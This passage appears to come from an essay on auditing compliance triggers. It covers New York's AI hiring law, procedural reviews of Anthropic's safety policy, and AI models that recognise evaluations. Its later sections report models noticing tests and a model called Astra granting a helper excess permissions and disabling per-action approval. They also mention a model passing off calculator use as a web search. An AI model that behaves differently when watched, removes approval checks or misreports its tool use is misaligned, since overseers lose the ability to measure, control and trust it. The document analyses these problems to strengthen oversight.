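Testing whether a trigger fired is even harder for a city than for a company, because the city often can't see whether the trigger's condition was met. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen candidates. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

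An independent auditor must compare how often the tool selects people of different races and genders. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, women have an "impact ratio" of 0.75. But the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, so two audits with similar ratios may not be equally thorough.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a finding that only 19 audits appeared in the law's first six months. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, also found that few employers had posted audits, but could not conclude that the others were breaking the law, because they might not use a tool that it covers.

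In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because the city's compliance reviews were inaccurate. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, whereas the city's consumer protection department had found one.

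The state auditors re-examined cases that the city had passed, which effectively served the purpose of a random review, although 32 companies are too few to give a reliable rate for the whole city. They also ran a seeded test by calling the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools. They could only call the breaches "potential". According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular difficulty identifying breaches when employers did not disclose that they used AI.

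New York City has a similar problem with its own AI systems. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) says the city relies on its agencies to report which tools they use. A city spokesperson responded that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. That count, too, can rise without anyone knowing how many tools agencies have left out.

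The city could make silence informative by requiring every employer above a certain size to declare whether it uses a covered tool. Inspectors could then check a sample of the employers that said no. The EU's AI Act similarly makes providers register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk tier.

### Audits of developers' procedures

Anthropic's safety policy calls for an outside review of the company's compliance about once a year. The review covers the policy's "main procedural commitments" and is to focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The clause does not require Anthropic to publish the results. Anthropic also reviews its own compliance and lets staff report possible breaches anonymously, with quarterly updates to the board.

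Anthropic's October 2024 review of its own first year shows the kinds of problems a procedural check can find. The company had completed one set of evaluations three days late. Some evaluations also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason in writing or choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that both problems posed little risk.

The late evaluations clearly breached the rule, but they probably mattered less than the missing techniques, since leaving those out could make a dangerous model look safe. A reviewer who checked only dates and signatures would find the delay but not the missing techniques. Anthropic responded to the delay by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. That may have been sensible, but it also means a later reviewer could find better compliance because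 the rule had been loosened.

A procedural review is also weak where a trigger depends on the company's own judgment. Anthropic must commission an external review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests the review. If neither has happened, a procedural reviewer would find no breach, even if the model had crossed the threshold. To find that error, the reviewer would have to examine the evidence about the model.

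*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The law was signed in July, and the audits begin in 2028. Such audits don't depend on the company choosing to commission them, but a developer that writes a vague policy could still pass an audit against it.

### Models that recognise a test

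A serious problem with all seeded tests of AI models is that the model may realise it is being tested. If it then behaves more carefully than usual, the measured miss rate will be too low. The rate could also be too high. In the UK institute's exercises, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and may have attacked targets it would have left alone in reality.

Models can easily recognise many tests. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, whether conversations came from real use or an evaluation. The model labelled traditional tests as evaluations almost every time, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

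Apollo checked models' written reasoning for statements that they were being evaluated. In tests reported by OpenAI, it found such statements in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's samples at the high setting. Given these results and the three days it had for testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about how well aligned it was.

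These percentages vary a lot between tests. In Apollo's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.5 mentioned being tested in 43% of samples and Sol in 16%, according to the news site Forkast. A model with a lower percentage might notice tests just as often but write it down less. OpenAI found Astra much better than Sol at controlling what appears in its reasoning.

A tester can discard the cases in which the model mentioned a test. If a model recognised half of 300 seeded cases and the other 150 produced no misses, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 2% instead of 1%. This helps only if the model mentions every test it recognises.

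Another approach is to make tests out of real work. OpenAI calls its version Deployment Simulation:

1. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow it to use their data, and removes identifying details.
2. It deletes the old model's final reply.
3. The new model, not yet released, writes a reply to the same conversation.
4. Automated graders look for unwanted behaviour and count how often it occurs.

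GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones. OpenAI's predictions typically differed from what happened after release by a factor of 1.5. The method can also reveal problems that nobody had listed. For example, it would have caught a model using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a web search.

The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, so it could easily miss a rare disaster. It also works best for companies with access to private conversations. When OpenAI tried it with 100,000 conversations from a public collection, as an outside auditor might, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

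Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that keep changing. OpenAI has another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When that model had enough background information, a judge model could hardly tell simulated sessions from real ones.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra received about 57% fewer flags than Sol, so awareness expressed in the models' reasoning does not seem to explain Astra's better result.

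In one flagged session, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper more permissions than it needed and turned off approval for individual actions. A later test of the helper would have found no missed confirmations, because Astra had removed the requirement to ask.

Whether the agent can recognize a test matters less when something else enforces the trigger. A server that blocks the deletion of protected branches will do so whether or not the agent thinks it is being tested. A tester can show that the block works with a few seeded deletion attempts, and can repeat them whenever someone changes the settings.
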